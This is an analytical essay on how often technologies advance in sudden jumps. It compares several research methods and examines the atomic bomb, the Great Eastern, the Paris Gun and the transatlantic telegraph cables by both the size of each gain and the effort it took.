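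But Sood and colleagues count any improvement as a step, "however small". If the best battery on the market stays the same for three years and then improves by 2 percent, they count that as a wait followed by a step. Their finding is strong evidence that progress is uneven from year to year, but it does not show that technologies often leap decades ahead.

They also found that as more technologies competed in a market, steps became smaller and the waits between them longer. The smaller steps fit Christiano's expectation that crowded fields advance more smoothly, but the longer waits fit it less well. The researchers also measured competition by the number of rival technologies, rather than by people or money.

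#### Exponential growth

Park and Magee came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that "no known results demonstrate statistically reliable discontinuities in performance". Their claim comes from a review of earlier work, not a new survey of jumps, and rests mainly on a data set that Magee and others published in 2016. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) reports that the data set contains 71 metrics in 28 technological domains. Performance improved exponentially, at rates from 3.1 percent a year in the slowest domain to 65 percent in the fastest. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) reports that the rate within a domain stayed roughly constant over time.

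Park and Magee suggest that many supposed jumps are only gaps in the data. In a domain that improves by 65 percent a year, performance rises about twelvefold in five years. A historian with no records from those years will see a twelvefold jump, even though progress was steady. In a domain that improves by 3.1 percent a year, performance would rise only 16 percent over the same gap.

This objection is strong against anyone who identifies discontinuities by the size of the gain alone, but much weaker against AI Impacts, whose formula shows no jump when data are missing from a steady trend. Missing data can still mislead AI Impacts if they make the earlier trend look too slow, and it suspects that this happened with two obscure 18th-century cotton gins. But a series of forgotten explosives is unlikely to have filled the gap between TNT and the atomic bomb.

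A good exponential fit over many decades also doesn't rule out jumps. For piston engines, a curve fitted to 22 measurements between 1896 and 1971 accounts for 79 percent of the variation, which still allows quite large departures from the curve.

#### Electronic components

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used about 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two electronics distributors. They chose 29 capabilities by hand, including the clock speed of memory chips. For each capability and year, they found the level that separated the best 1 percent of products from the rest, and tracked the highest level reached so far.

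A rise of more than about 1.26-fold between observations counted as a substantial advance, and a run of consecutive years with such rises counted as one episode. Of the 63 episodes, 49 lasted a single observed year. Across 73 three-year windows that each began with an advance, the first year supplied an average of 79.3 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

By the standards of the AI Impacts survey, a gain that barely passes the 1.26-fold threshold would not count as a ten-year jump in any of Magee's domains. It is about seven and a half years of progress in the slowest domain and less than six months in the fastest. The pattern does hold for bigger gains, since all 18 episodes that passed a 2.5-fold threshold also lasted one year. But a 2.5-fold gain is ordinary in a domain that improves by 65 percent a year and goes two years without a new product.

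Because each window starts at an advance, its first year always includes progress, so chance alone would also make progress look concentrated. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong found 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations, or about 11 percent. If every capability had an 11 percent chance of a fixed-size advance each year, independent of other years, and otherwise stood still, about 89 percent of episodes would last one year. The first year would supply about 89 percent of the average three-year gain. Both figures are higher than what M'Hamdi and Jeong observed. The comparison is rough because the 29 hand-picked capabilities may have advanced more often than the wider set. Still, their results show that components improve in separate bursts, but don't show that the bursts are unusually large or more concentrated than chance would produce.

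They also tested whether data on ordinary products helps predict advances in the best ones. They added 20 measures of the products on sale and their makers to forecasts that used only the past movement of the best products, and the forecasts became slightly worse. The catalogues have no prices or sales figures, so better data on demand might still improve the forecasts.

#### Records counted in attempts

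*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measures progress by the number of attempts between one record and the next, whereas all of the researchers above measured it in calendar time. It covers more than 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconductors, protein structures, programming contests and Formula 1 racing. About 85 percent of the attempts came from Kaggle, a data science competition website, but the main patterns appeared in every domain.

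There are two simple ways in which records might accumulate. If every attempt were a random draw from the same distribution, the *n*th attempt would have a chance of 1/*n* of beating all the earlier ones. The expected number of records after *n* attempts would be:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

If each attempt were an independent random draw, about 7.5 of the first thousand attempts would set a record by beating every earlier one, and about 14 of the first million would. If people could always build on the best version with the same chance of success, the number of records would rise in proportion to attempts. Yin and Wang found that the real number grew faster than under random drawing but more slowly than in proportion to attempts.

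They explain this with a model in which a solution has many components. Sometimes an innovator redraws every component at random. Otherwise, the innovator keeps the best solution so far and works on one component until it improves, then moves to the next. A component that nobody has worked on recently is easier to improve, so one success tends to lead to another. When the current component is already very good, the innovator makes many attempts without setting a new record.

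The records therefore cluster, and the longer people had gone without one, the longer they were likely to wait for the next. This gives some independent support to Grace's idea that a jump is a sign of more fast progress to come, and it counts against the intuition that a stagnant field is due for a breakthrough. The support is only partial because Yin and Wang count every record equally, however small or large the improvement.

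### How one history can give four answers

If a technology did not improve for nine years, doubled in the tenth, and repeated this for a century, each group of researchers would describe it differently.

| Method | Result for this technology |
|---|---|
| Fitting an exponential curve, as in Magee's data | Growth of about 7 percent a year, with a nearly perfect fit |
| The model of Sood and colleagues | Regular steps with ten-year waits |
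| The measures of M'Hamdi and Jeong | Every episode lasts one year and supplies the whole three-year gain |
| The AI Impacts formula | No discontinuities after the trend is established |

AI Impacts finds no jump because each doubling equals ten years of progress and comes ten years after the last one. The exponential fits well because the steps are small compared with the total rise over the century. All four descriptions are correct, so a forecaster can't treat them as competing estimates of the same rate.

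The researchers also differed in which achievements they counted. Sood and colleagues, like M'Hamdi and Jeong, used only products that people could buy, while AI Impacts accepted any record for which it had data. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, would not appear in data on passenger services, because nobody could buy a ticket. By the time a technology is on sale, its makers have often had years to improve it. Commercial data may therefore miss jumps that appear in records, and records may exaggerate how suddenly a capability becomes useful.

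Extreme jumps would also be easy to miss in a small sample of ordinary markets. If one metric in twenty has a jump of more than a century, a study of 14 technologies with one metric each would find none about half the time.

### A base rate for an unselected trend

Nobody has yet applied one careful definition of a jump to a random sample of metrics, which Grace lists as an open task. About 0.1 percent a year is a reasonable starting figure for the rate of large robust jumps in a modern metric not selected for jumpiness. The AI Impacts trends had a somewhat higher rate after 1800, but they were much more likely than usual to contain jumps. Sempere's less biased list gives about the same figure for whole technologies, which have more chances to jump than single metrics. The true rate is therefore probably below 0.1 percent, and AI Impacts' pooled rate of 0.02 percent is a sensible low estimate.

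| Chance per year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

These figures assume the same chance every year, which is doubtful if progress clusters. The chance is probably higher for the size of an object or another single feature, and lower for a broad measure of performance. Smaller jumps are more common, but not by much if only robust ones are counted. AI Impacts found 20 robust jumps of ten years or more, compared with 14 of a century or more.

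The number of metrics matters more. For someone who would be alarmed by a jump in any of 20 metrics, the chance of at least one jump over the next ten years is about 18 percent at the higher rate, if the metrics are independent. Related metrics tend to jump together, which makes the real chance smaller. But even when the rate for each metric is low, there can be a fair chance that something important jumps.

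To estimate the chance that a technology will reach a particular level suddenly, use the share of progress that comes from jumps rather than the yearly rate of jumps. Suppose a metric rises from 0 to 100 over a century, with 86 points gained gradually and 14 in a single jump. The chance that a randomly chosen year contains the jump is 1 percent, but the chance that a randomly chosen level falls inside it is 14 percent. AI Impacts attributes 14 percent of progress to large robust jumps, but this figure comes from the same skewed sample, so it is probably also too high for an ordinary trend.

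All these rates concern gains in capability, and none of the researchers measured how difficult each step was. AI Impacts counted years, which can pass with hardly anyone working on a problem. Grace asks whether trends jump less when more effort goes into them, and whether jumps come from insights more than from established methods, but leaves both questions open. Yin and Wang come closest because they count attempts, but an attempt can be anything from an entry in a programming contest to a new superconducting material. They also do not compare the number of attempts with the size of the gain. In the programming contests, records came about 2.3 times as often when everyone could see the best solution so far, so the same step can take more attempts when rivals keep their work secret.

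Forecasters cannot use a base rate of jumps to estimate how often an easy step has unlocked a great capability, because the rate does not account for how hard each step was. The AI Impacts list, for example, counts the atomic bomb and the 1987 superconductor as one event each, although the bomb took an enormous wartime programme and the superconductor took about a year of follow-up work.

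## The atomic bomb on both measures

Historians have good figures on both how large a jump in capability the atomic bomb was and how much work it took. The United States kept detailed records of its programme's spending and staffing, and physicists know roughly how powerful the first bombs were.

### Explosive energy per kilogram

Engineers compare explosives by relative effectiveness, the kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. Gunpowder scores about 0.5, and the best chemical explosives of 1940 scored almost 2. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scored about 4,500.

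On these rounded figures, explosives doubled in strength twice in about a thousand years, or once every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes another 11.1 doublings:

jump on an exponential trend = log₂(4,500 / 2) × 500 − 5 ≈ 5,600 years

On a straight line, explosives had gained 1.5 points in a thousand years, or 0.0015 points a year:

jump on a linear trend = (4,500 − 2) / 0.0015 − 5 ≈ 3 million years

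AI Impacts published a figure of about 7,000 years. Most of the difference comes from rounding the score of hexanitrobenzene, the strongest explosive before the bomb, from 1.8 to 2. If gunpowder scored 0.5 in the year 800 and hexanitrobenzene 1.8 in 1942, explosive strength doubled about every 620 years, and the jump comes to about 7,000 years. Small changes in the old trend matter because the formula extends it over eleven doublings.

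AI Impacts also tried a linear trend and an exponential trend that ignores gunpowder, and reports that the bomb was more than 3,000 years of progress ahead of both. The linear trend gives millions of years, so the 3,000 presumably comes from the exponential. The answers differ by a factor of about a thousand, but even the smallest is far above the hundred years that count as a large discontinuity. All of them slightly understate the gain, because the 4,500 is based on the weight of the whole bomb, while the figures for chemical explosives leave out the casing.

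Fat Man used very little of the energy that fission can release. It weighed about 4.6 tonnes, but only about a kilogram of its material fissioned to produce an explosion equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT. Even so, it was thousands of times as powerful per kilogram as any earlier explosive. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that by 1960 the best weapons were 5 million times as powerful as TNT per kilogram. That is another ten doublings in fifteen years, or about 5,000 more years of progress at the pre-nuclear rate.

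### Explosive energy per dollar

A government that wants to blow things up cheaply cares about price more than weight. AI Impacts estimated the cost of explosive energy in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, production cost only | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
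| US weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

On these figures, the first atomic bombs were no cheaper than TNT, and much more expensive once development costs are included. The $111,000 figure is based on a programme cost of $20 billion spread over the nine bombs that the United States had built by the summer of 1946.

The cost evidence is thin. The figure for an early bomb's production cost comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission what his bomb cost, and the pilot said about $25 million (about $335 million in 2014 dollars). The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the material, so a finished conventional bomb may have cost much more. AI Impacts also had no long series of earlier prices, so it could not calculate a jump.

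Haste may explain why the first bombs cost so much. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests that the bomb could have been much cheaper, but that the United States kept paying to get it sooner until it was only about as cost-effective as older weapons. If so, the rough match in price reflects wartime budgets more than nuclear technology. The much lower cost of later weapons fits this explanation, although the $400 figure is very rough and some of those weapons may be refurbished old ones.

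### What the price per ton leaves out

One objection is that a conventional raid needs far more aircraft. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study published in 1946, estimated that matching the damage and casualties at Hiroshima would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of conventional bombs, and that matching those at Nagasaki would have taken 125 B-29s carrying 1,200 tons. AI Impacts raises the same objection to its own estimate, since the planes and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they carried.

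But the Survey's figures also show that tons of TNT overstate what an atomic bomb could destroy. Fat Man released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT but did as much damage as 1,200 tons of ordinary bombs. A huge explosion hits the area beneath it much harder than is needed to destroy it, while bombers can spread small bombs over a city.

At the price of TNT, 1,200 tons of bombs cost about $13 million in 2014 dollars, against $335 million for Fat Man. By this rough calculation, the atomic raid was cheaper only if each of the 124 extra bomber flights needed for a conventional raid cost more than about $2.6 million, counting fuel, bomb casings, wear and the risk to aircraft and crew. For Hiroshima, the figure is $1.4 million. Both figures seem high for aircraft that usually came back, so avoiding those flights probably did not make the first bombs cheaper than conventional bombing.

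Christiano reaches a more favourable result in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* by comparing the cost per person killed. He uses a figure of about $10,000 per death for firebombing and assumes that each atomic bomb killed about 100,000 people, which makes each bomb worth about $1 billion of firebombing. On that basis, the two bombs of 1945 roughly repaid the cost of developing them, and by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper than firebombing.

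The wartime half of this claim is shaky. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey counted about 100,000 dead in Hiroshima and Nagasaki together, which would halve the value of each bomb, though some later estimates exceed 150,000. Firebombing could also be much deadlier than the average suggests. The Survey attributes about 185,000 deaths and injuries to the first major fire raid on Tokyo, in March 1945, more than it counted in either Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Christiano's claim about 1950 is safer, because by then the United States had spread the development cost over more than a hundred weapons.

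#### Speed and defence

Cost may be the wrong measure for a war. One reply to Christiano proposed counting the time needed to destroy each target. According to Time's *World War III Preview*, General Henry Arnold, who had commanded the US Army Air Forces, thought that with atomic bombs, the B-29s could have done in one day everything they did to Japan, using $200 million worth of bombs. At $25 million each, that would buy only eight, so he was presumably assuming a much lower price.

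Atomic bombs also made air defence much harder. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) wrote that before the atomic bomb, defenders could hope to keep up with attackers, because fighters and anti-aircraft guns could be extremely effective against bombers. A defence that stops nine bombers in ten would save most of a city from a conventional raid, but would not save it from an atomic raid, in which one bomber getting through is enough to destroy the city.

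At first, the United States had too few bombs to use this advantage fully. According to another reply to Christiano, it had fewer than 100 as late as 1948, and would have had to deliver them in bombers that were slow compared with the new jet fighters. One bomb also did not destroy most of Hiroshima's capacity to produce. The Survey found that the large factories on the edge of the city, which accounted for 74 percent of its industrial output, were almost undamaged and could have resumed nearly normal work within 30 days. The capability that nuclear weapons gave the United States therefore grew over several years, even though energy per kilogram jumped in one day.

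### The effort behind the first bombs

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, in December 1938. The United States tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, about six and a half years later. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the development of the atomic bomb*, divides this period into half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three years of major commitment. The US government spent about $15 million during the period of minor commitment and more than a hundred times as much during the period of major commitment.

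The Manhattan Project cost $1.83 billion in total, equal to only nine days of American war spending. A common conversion puts this at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, while Ord puts it at about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. The project took about 220,000 person-years of work. Employment peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000, almost one in a thousand US residents.

The bomb was a gain of 11.1 doublings, so each took about 20,000 person-years. Nobody knows how many people worked on better explosives over the previous thousand years. If 40 people were working at any one time, they also needed 20,000 person-years per doubling, and greater effort accounts for the whole jump. If there were 400, the atomic programme was ten times as productive per person, and if there were four, it was a tenth as productive. As with pumps and chips, the result also depends on the scale. In points of relative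 effectiveness instead of doublings, the atomic programme would look over 500 times as productive per person as a steady group of 40.

The jump needed both the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and a huge programme to exploit it. Money and labour alone could not have produced it earlier. A government that had hired 125,000 chemists in 1900 might have had hexanitrobenzene decades early, but no chemical explosive comes close to a score of 4,500.

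Most of the work was building plants, which took about two-thirds of both the money and the person-years. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, accounted for 4 percent of the cost, and other research and development for another 4 percent. Ord distinguishes between "insight", sudden progress by very talented people, and "grind", steady progress that money and less skilled labour can produce. He warns that cost understates how hard the insight was to get, because good scientists were scarce and no country could train many more before the war ended.

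### Which steps were small

Ord breaks the bomb down into prerequisites and grades each by difficulty. An easy step is one that almost every major power could complete in less than a year. A medium step is one where some major powers failed or lost years. A hard step took a concerted effort of about a year by the best people in the world. An extreme step took many years of research worldwide, or the largest industrial project ever attempted.

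He bases the grades on how long a step took, how many programmes failed at it and the details of the case. The comparison is unusually good because the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all tried to build a bomb.

| Prerequisite | What happened |
|---|---|
| Discovering fission | Physicists produced it in 1934 but took four years to recognise it |
| Seeing that fission might cause a chain reaction | Three scientists did so independently within about a week |
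| Major political commitment | Only the United States made one during the war, after three slow years |
| Using fast neutrons in a uranium bomb | The US programme missed the idea for two years, until the British explained it |
| Separating uranium-235 | Took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget |
| Designing a uranium bomb | Easy compared with the other parts |
| Finding a good reactor layout | The physicist Leo Szilard took days; the German programme first tried it in 1945 |
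| Designing a plutonium bomb | Exceptionally difficult, and probably impossible in time without three key experts |

Separating uranium was the most expensive step. Natural uranium is only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that the first type of bomb needs. The rest is chemically identical and weighs almost the same, so workers needed enormous plants to separate the two by their slight difference in weight. Plutonium, which a reactor makes from ordinary uranium, is much easier to separate because it is a different element. But an explosion has to squeeze it very quickly and evenly, or the chain reaction starts too early and the bomb fizzles.

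A mistake in one easy step could hold back a whole programme. Britain and Germany both mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons, perhaps because their samples were impure, and ruled it out for reactors. The Americans later corrected the British, but the Germans never found the mistake and had to rely on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The Soviet Union measured graphite correctly but considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and graphite, which do not work with natural uranium. Measuring graphite correctly or arranging the materials differently would have taken little work, but a country that lacked either had no usable graphite reactor. These steps are complementary, as in Kremer's model, so the difficulty of the bomb is hard to judge from the difficulty of each step.

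The cost of the Manhattan Project also overstates the minimum effort needed to build an atomic bomb. One kind of bomb would have been enough, but the Americans built both uranium and plutonium bombs, and tried several ways of separating uranium at once. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route, so building only plutonium bombs would have saved perhaps three-quarters of the money spent on the two. But in 1942 nobody knew which route would work.

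Uranium could have been separated much more cheaply with centrifuges, machines that separate the heavier atoms by spinning. American, British and Soviet engineers all gave up on them during the war. Afterwards, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made them work with fairly minor changes that used existing engineering techniques. Centrifuges turned out to be about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too soon and then only adjusted it.

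### Building the second bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the American test. The interval doesn't show how long it takes to build a bomb independently, because Soviet spies had supplied a great deal of information. In 1943 they reported that the Americans and British were designing reactors for natural uranium, and Soviet physicists then worked out the right layout almost immediately. The physicists also learned about plutonium from spies.

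The most valuable information may have been that a bomb was possible at all. Before 1945, a government could spend a fortune and get nothing, because nobody knew how much would be enough. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme at once. Three days after Nagasaki, the Americans published an official account of their work, the Smyth Report, leaving out the most sensitive details. In the second edition, they deleted a sentence about a problem in running reactors. Soviet readers compared the two editions, noticed the deletion and realised that the problem was important.

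Later states could therefore skip much of the search but not the industrial work. A country still needs uranium-235 or plutonium, and producing either remains the main obstacle. Centrifuges have made enriching uranium much easier than it was for the Americans, but it still requires unusual equipment that other countries can detect. According to one reply to Christiano, any country with a hundred good engineers could build a bomb once the secret was out, but that can only be true of the design.

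Without the war, the first bomb might have taken longer and cost less. The historian Richard Rhodes told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the bomb was essentially inevitable after the discovery of fission, though perhaps not at such speed. *reflections on making the atomic bomb*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, includes a guess that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries. A delay of a few years would barely have reduced a jump of 7,000 years.

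### Critical mass and the chain reaction

People often confuse the jump in the history of explosives with the sudden change inside a nuclear reactor or bomb when it reaches critical mass. Early reactors were called piles because engineers built them by stacking blocks of uranium and graphite. Adding blocks does little at first, but eventually one more block starts a chain reaction that keeps going on its own.

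A single number, *k*, controls this change. It is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If one nucleus splits, *k* nuclei split in the next generation, *k*² in the one after that, and *kⁿ* after *n* generations. For 1,000 generations:

| *k* | Fissions in the 1,000th generation for each one at the start |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 |
| 1.00 | 1 |
| 1.01 | about 21,000 |

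Raising *k* by 2 percent, from 0.99 to 1.01, multiplies the result by almost 500 million. Size affects *k* because neutrons escape through the surface. A ball of uranium twice as wide has eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes and *k* is higher. The critical mass is the amount of uranium at which *k* reaches 1.

A bomb needs a *k* well above 1. Ord notes that the reaction has to grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude to split a useful share of the nuclei. That takes about 67 generations if *k* is 2, but more than 4,600 if *k* is 1.01. Meanwhile, the heat pushes the material apart. This is why slow neutrons, which work well in a reactor, would only make a bomb fizzle.

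Engineers can tell when a pile is approaching critical mass. While *k* is below 1, each starting fission leads to a total of 1 / (1 − *k*) fissions, including itself. The total is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. An engineer can measure this total after each layer is added, plot its inverse, which shrinks towards zero, and estimate how many more layers the pile needs.

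Grace points out that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually have the nuclear pile in mind, where a small addition starts a process that runs much faster than its builders. The historical jump in explosives came from replacing chemical reactions with nuclear ones, not from the chain reaction, which chemical explosives also depend on. Even if nuclear weapons had improved smoothly from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the test in 1945, each of those years would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

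### Whether physics made the bomb exceptional

Christiano accepts that the bomb was a jump but does not think it counts much against gradualism. Physics allows only a few kinds of stored energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy. In the table that Grace uses, TNT holds 4.6 megajoules per kilogram and hydrogen, the best chemical fuel, holds 142. Tritium decay, the weakest nuclear source, holds about 580,000, and uranium fission about 80 million. No material in the table falls between 142 and 580,000, so explosives could hardly have improved gradually from one kind of energy to the other.

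A new technology can have a much higher physical limit than the old one without causing a jump in performance. Jet cars could in principle go much faster than cars with piston engines, but the first jet cars to beat the speed record beat it only slightly. Grace argues that nuclear weapons could not start out weak in the same way, because too little fissile material produces no nuclear explosion. Critical mass therefore contributed to the historical jump by ruling out weak first versions.

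A commenter objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. The Davy Crockett, a small American weapon, had a yield of only about 10 or 20 tons of TNT, and a badly made plutonium bomb can fizzle with a yield of less than a thousand tons. But even a weak explosion can be a large jump per kilogram. If Fat Man had fizzled at 1 percent of its yield, it would still have scored 45, more than 2,000 years ahead of the old trend. To score no better than hexanitrobenzene, it would have had to release less than a two-thousandth of the energy it did. Engineers can build small nuclear weapons, but that doesn't show that a gradual path from TNT was likely.

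Nuclear power draws on the same source of energy as the bomb, but Christiano does not think it was a major discontinuity. The owner of a power station cares mostly about cost, and a fuel that weighs a million times less does not make electricity a million times cheaper. A bomber crew cares about weight because it limits what they can carry. So the jump in energy per unit of weight produced a great military jump only because soldiers cared about weight.

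The physics also helps explain the size of the programme. If governments could have bought a slightly better explosive for a small sum, they would probably have started there and paid for each improvement as they went. Instead, they had to pay for nearly everything before they had a weapon. The war was a separate cause, and Grace regards it as a coincidence that the largest war in history began within a year of the discovery of fission.

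Gradualists can reasonably treat the bomb as an exception because the evidence that it would be exceptional existed beforehand. Measurements of atomic masses had already shown how much energy nuclei contain, so a physicist in 1930 could have predicted that any weapon able to release it would be far more powerful than TNT. Nobody could have predicted from those measurements whether or when such a weapon could be built. Gradualists should not get to dismiss every jump as an exception, since it is easy to find something exceptional about a jump after it has happened. The bomb is therefore strong evidence that a technology can jump thousands of years ahead, but weak evidence about technologies with no comparable gap in the underlying physics.

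### Where the bomb falls among the four combinations

The bomb as a whole combined large difficulty with a large gain. But different parts of the story fit each of the four combinations:

| Step and metric | Difficulty | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The whole programme, by energy per kilogram | Large | Large |
| The whole programme, by energy per dollar in 1945 | Large | None clear |
| Seeing that fission might cause a chain reaction | Small | None by itself |
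| The post-war centrifuge, by efficiency of separation | Small | Large |

The discovery of fission is the hardest step to classify. Hahn's experiment was tiny compared with the Manhattan Project, and the bomb would have been impossible without the experiment. But physicists and chemists around the world had missed fission for years, and 220,000 person-years of work followed its discovery, so counting it as an easy step with an enormous gain would leave out much of the difficulty.

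The centrifuge is a much better example of an easy step that unlocked a great deal. Small teams used existing engineering techniques to make an important part of the work about 50 times more efficient. But a centrifuge is useful for making a bomb only if people also know about fission, have uranium and can design the weapon, and most of that knowledge became available only through the earlier programmes.

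## Other historical cases on both measures

Few inventions have records as complete as the atomic bomb's. For most others, historians judge the effort from evidence such as a shipbuilder's bid, a count of lost cables or the number of years a problem stayed open. This evidence is too rough to calculate the effort in person-years, but it is usually enough to tell a hard step from an easy one.

### The *Great Eastern*

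In the early 1850s, a steamship sailing round Africa to India or Australia needed coal depots along the way. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel proposed the *Great Eastern*, a ship big enough to carry fuel for the whole round trip (Survey of London, *Southern Millwall*, 1994). No customer had asked for it. According to Cartwright's *SS Great Eastern*, the Australian Mail Company ordered two smaller ships instead, and Brunel went ahead in the hope that customers would come once the ship existed.

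The SS *Great Eastern* was hard to build. Brunel estimated a cost of £500,000, the builder John Scott Russell bid £370,000, and the final cost was £750,000, according to EBSCO's *Brunel's SS Great Eastern*. The launch alone cost £120,000 against a budget of £14,000. The hull weighed over 12,000 tons, more than anyone had ever tried to move. On the first day of the launch, in November 1857, it slid about four feet and a worker died. Brunel did not get it afloat until the end of January. The project bankrupted both Scott Russell and the company that had ordered the ship. According to Historic England's *Site of the launch ways of the SS Great Eastern*, nowhere else in the world had the skills and resources to build a ship of that size.

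Estimates of the gain in size differ widely. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) puts the ship 416 years ahead of an exponential trend by tonnage and 407 years ahead by weight. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* puts it only about 40 years ahead by length. The choice of length over weight cannot explain the difference by itself. If ships keep their proportions and grow exponentially, both the trend and the jump are three times as large for weight as for length on a logarithmic scale, so the number of years is the same.

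The two figures for how far ahead the *Great Eastern* was differ mostly because they use different comparisons. The 400 years come from extending the earlier growth of British warships, which would have produced a ship of that size around 2270. The 40 years match the time other shipbuilders took to produce the first longer ship, the *Oceanic*, which appeared in 1899.

Part of the *Great Eastern*'s jump in size came from the use of iron. Wooden warships were reaching their size limit in the 1850s, and the longest, at about 335 feet, strained until their seams opened. Iron hulls removed that limit, and in 1860 the iron warship *Warrior* was also 77 years ahead of the tonnage trend. But iron doesn't explain the whole jump, because the iron liner *Persia*, the largest ship in the world only three years before the *Great Eastern*, was barely bigger than the largest warships. The rest came from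 Brunel's willingness to spend investors' money on a much larger ship.

Investors got very little from the Great Eastern. The ship never carried passengers to India or Australia. By the time it was ready, miners had found coal in Australia, which made refuelling there easier. On the Atlantic, smaller ships were faster, and few harbours could take the Great Eastern. It could carry 4,000 passengers, but its first voyage to New York had 35 paying passengers and a crew of 418.

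In 1864 the mortgage holders sold the *Great Eastern* at auction in Liverpool. The auctioneer said the ship had cost £900,000, and bidding opened at £20,000, according to European Times' *The Sale of the 'Great Eastern' Steamship*. It sold for £25,000. The buyers had also bought some of the old owners' debts, so they paid about £80,000 in total, still less than a tenth of what the ship had cost to build.

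At that price the ship became useful. Its huge hold suited it to carrying telegraph cable, and over the next decade it laid several cables across the Atlantic and one across the Indian Ocean. The *Great Eastern* was a costly failure for its first investors, but the usual description of the ship itself as a failure is wrong. An expensive step can unlock a use that nobody paid for, although in this case the use became practical only after bankruptcies had lowered the ship's price.

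### The Paris Gun

The Paris Gun was the largest gun of the First World War, and its record for altitude was an accident of its range. On a flat Earth without air, the simple formulas used earlier for missiles give the greatest height *H* of a shell from its range *R* and the angle of the barrel *θ*:

*H* = *R* tan *θ* / 4

A shell fired 75 miles at 45 degrees has to rise almost 19 miles. To reach 25 miles, the gunners would have had to aim at about 53 degrees, which is plausible, since a steeper shot gets the shell out of the thick lower air sooner. The German army needed the shell to reach Paris and had no use for the height itself.

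The formula also suggests that the jump was smaller than Grace's figures imply. Grace gives the earlier record as about one mile, also set by a German gun. But any gun with a range of more than four miles when fired at 45 degrees would have beaten that, and heavy artillery could shoot much further by 1918. A balloon also carried James Glaisher and Henry Coxwell several miles above England in 1862. The Paris Gun's shells still went far higher, but a fair estimate of the jump would start from a record of several miles.

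How much effort the Paris Gun took to build is also uncertain. The Germans dismantled the guns before they withdrew and never handed over the complete one that the Treaty of Versailles required, so even the guns' exact capabilities are unclear. A barrel that long was certainly hard to engineer. No other army had much reason to copy a gun that could do little except frighten a city, and its makers, unlike the owners of the *Great Eastern*, could not sell it for another use.

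### The Atlantic telegraph cables

The two Atlantic cables took great effort, including three failed attempts, and together they permanently changed communication. The first cable was much worse than the second, although the two are often described as one achievement.

The 1858 transatlantic cable took sixteen and a half hours to carry Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting, about ten minutes a word, and failed completely after six weeks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* nevertheless counts the cable as a jump of 2,085 years, because its measure is the time to send a 140-character message. At the speed of the Queen's greeting, that would have taken about four hours.

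The cable of 1866 is usually said to have carried about eight words a minute, roughly 80 times as fast as the first cable. It could have sent the Queen's message in about twelve minutes. A ship that took a week to cross had been faster than the first cable for messages longer than about 1,400 words. With the 1866 cable, that threshold rose to over 80,000 words, about the length of a novel. AI Impacts counts this second jump as 1,335 years of progress, fewer than the first, presumably because the first cable had already steepened the trend. But the second jump added much more to what people could do, and that gain lasted.

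Numbers this large can result from sparse data. By the same method, Columbus's second voyage in 1493 was 1,465 years ahead of trend, because it was faster than his first and the data contain almost nothing else from that time. Grace did not count it among the robust jumps. The cables are a more convincing case because ships had been getting steadily faster for decades before them, and no plausible improvement in ships would have delivered a message in four hours.

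The jump disappears if performance is measured as the amount of information a system can carry multiplied by the distance it carries it. On this metric, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts warns that the page contains uncorrected errors but thinks the conclusion still holds. The conclusion is plausible for the first cable at least. If a land line of the 1850s sent 20 words a minute over 100 miles, it carried 2,000 word-miles a minute, while the 1858 cable carried about 200 word-miles a minute over its 2,000 miles.

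Telegraph engineering therefore made no leap, but the time news took to reach London merchants from New York fell abruptly. Transatlantic delivery time seems the better measure here, because a message that stops at the coast of Ireland is of no use to someone in New York. The measure is narrow, since it excludes every technology that works only on land, but people had wanted faster news across the Atlantic long before they could send it by electricity.

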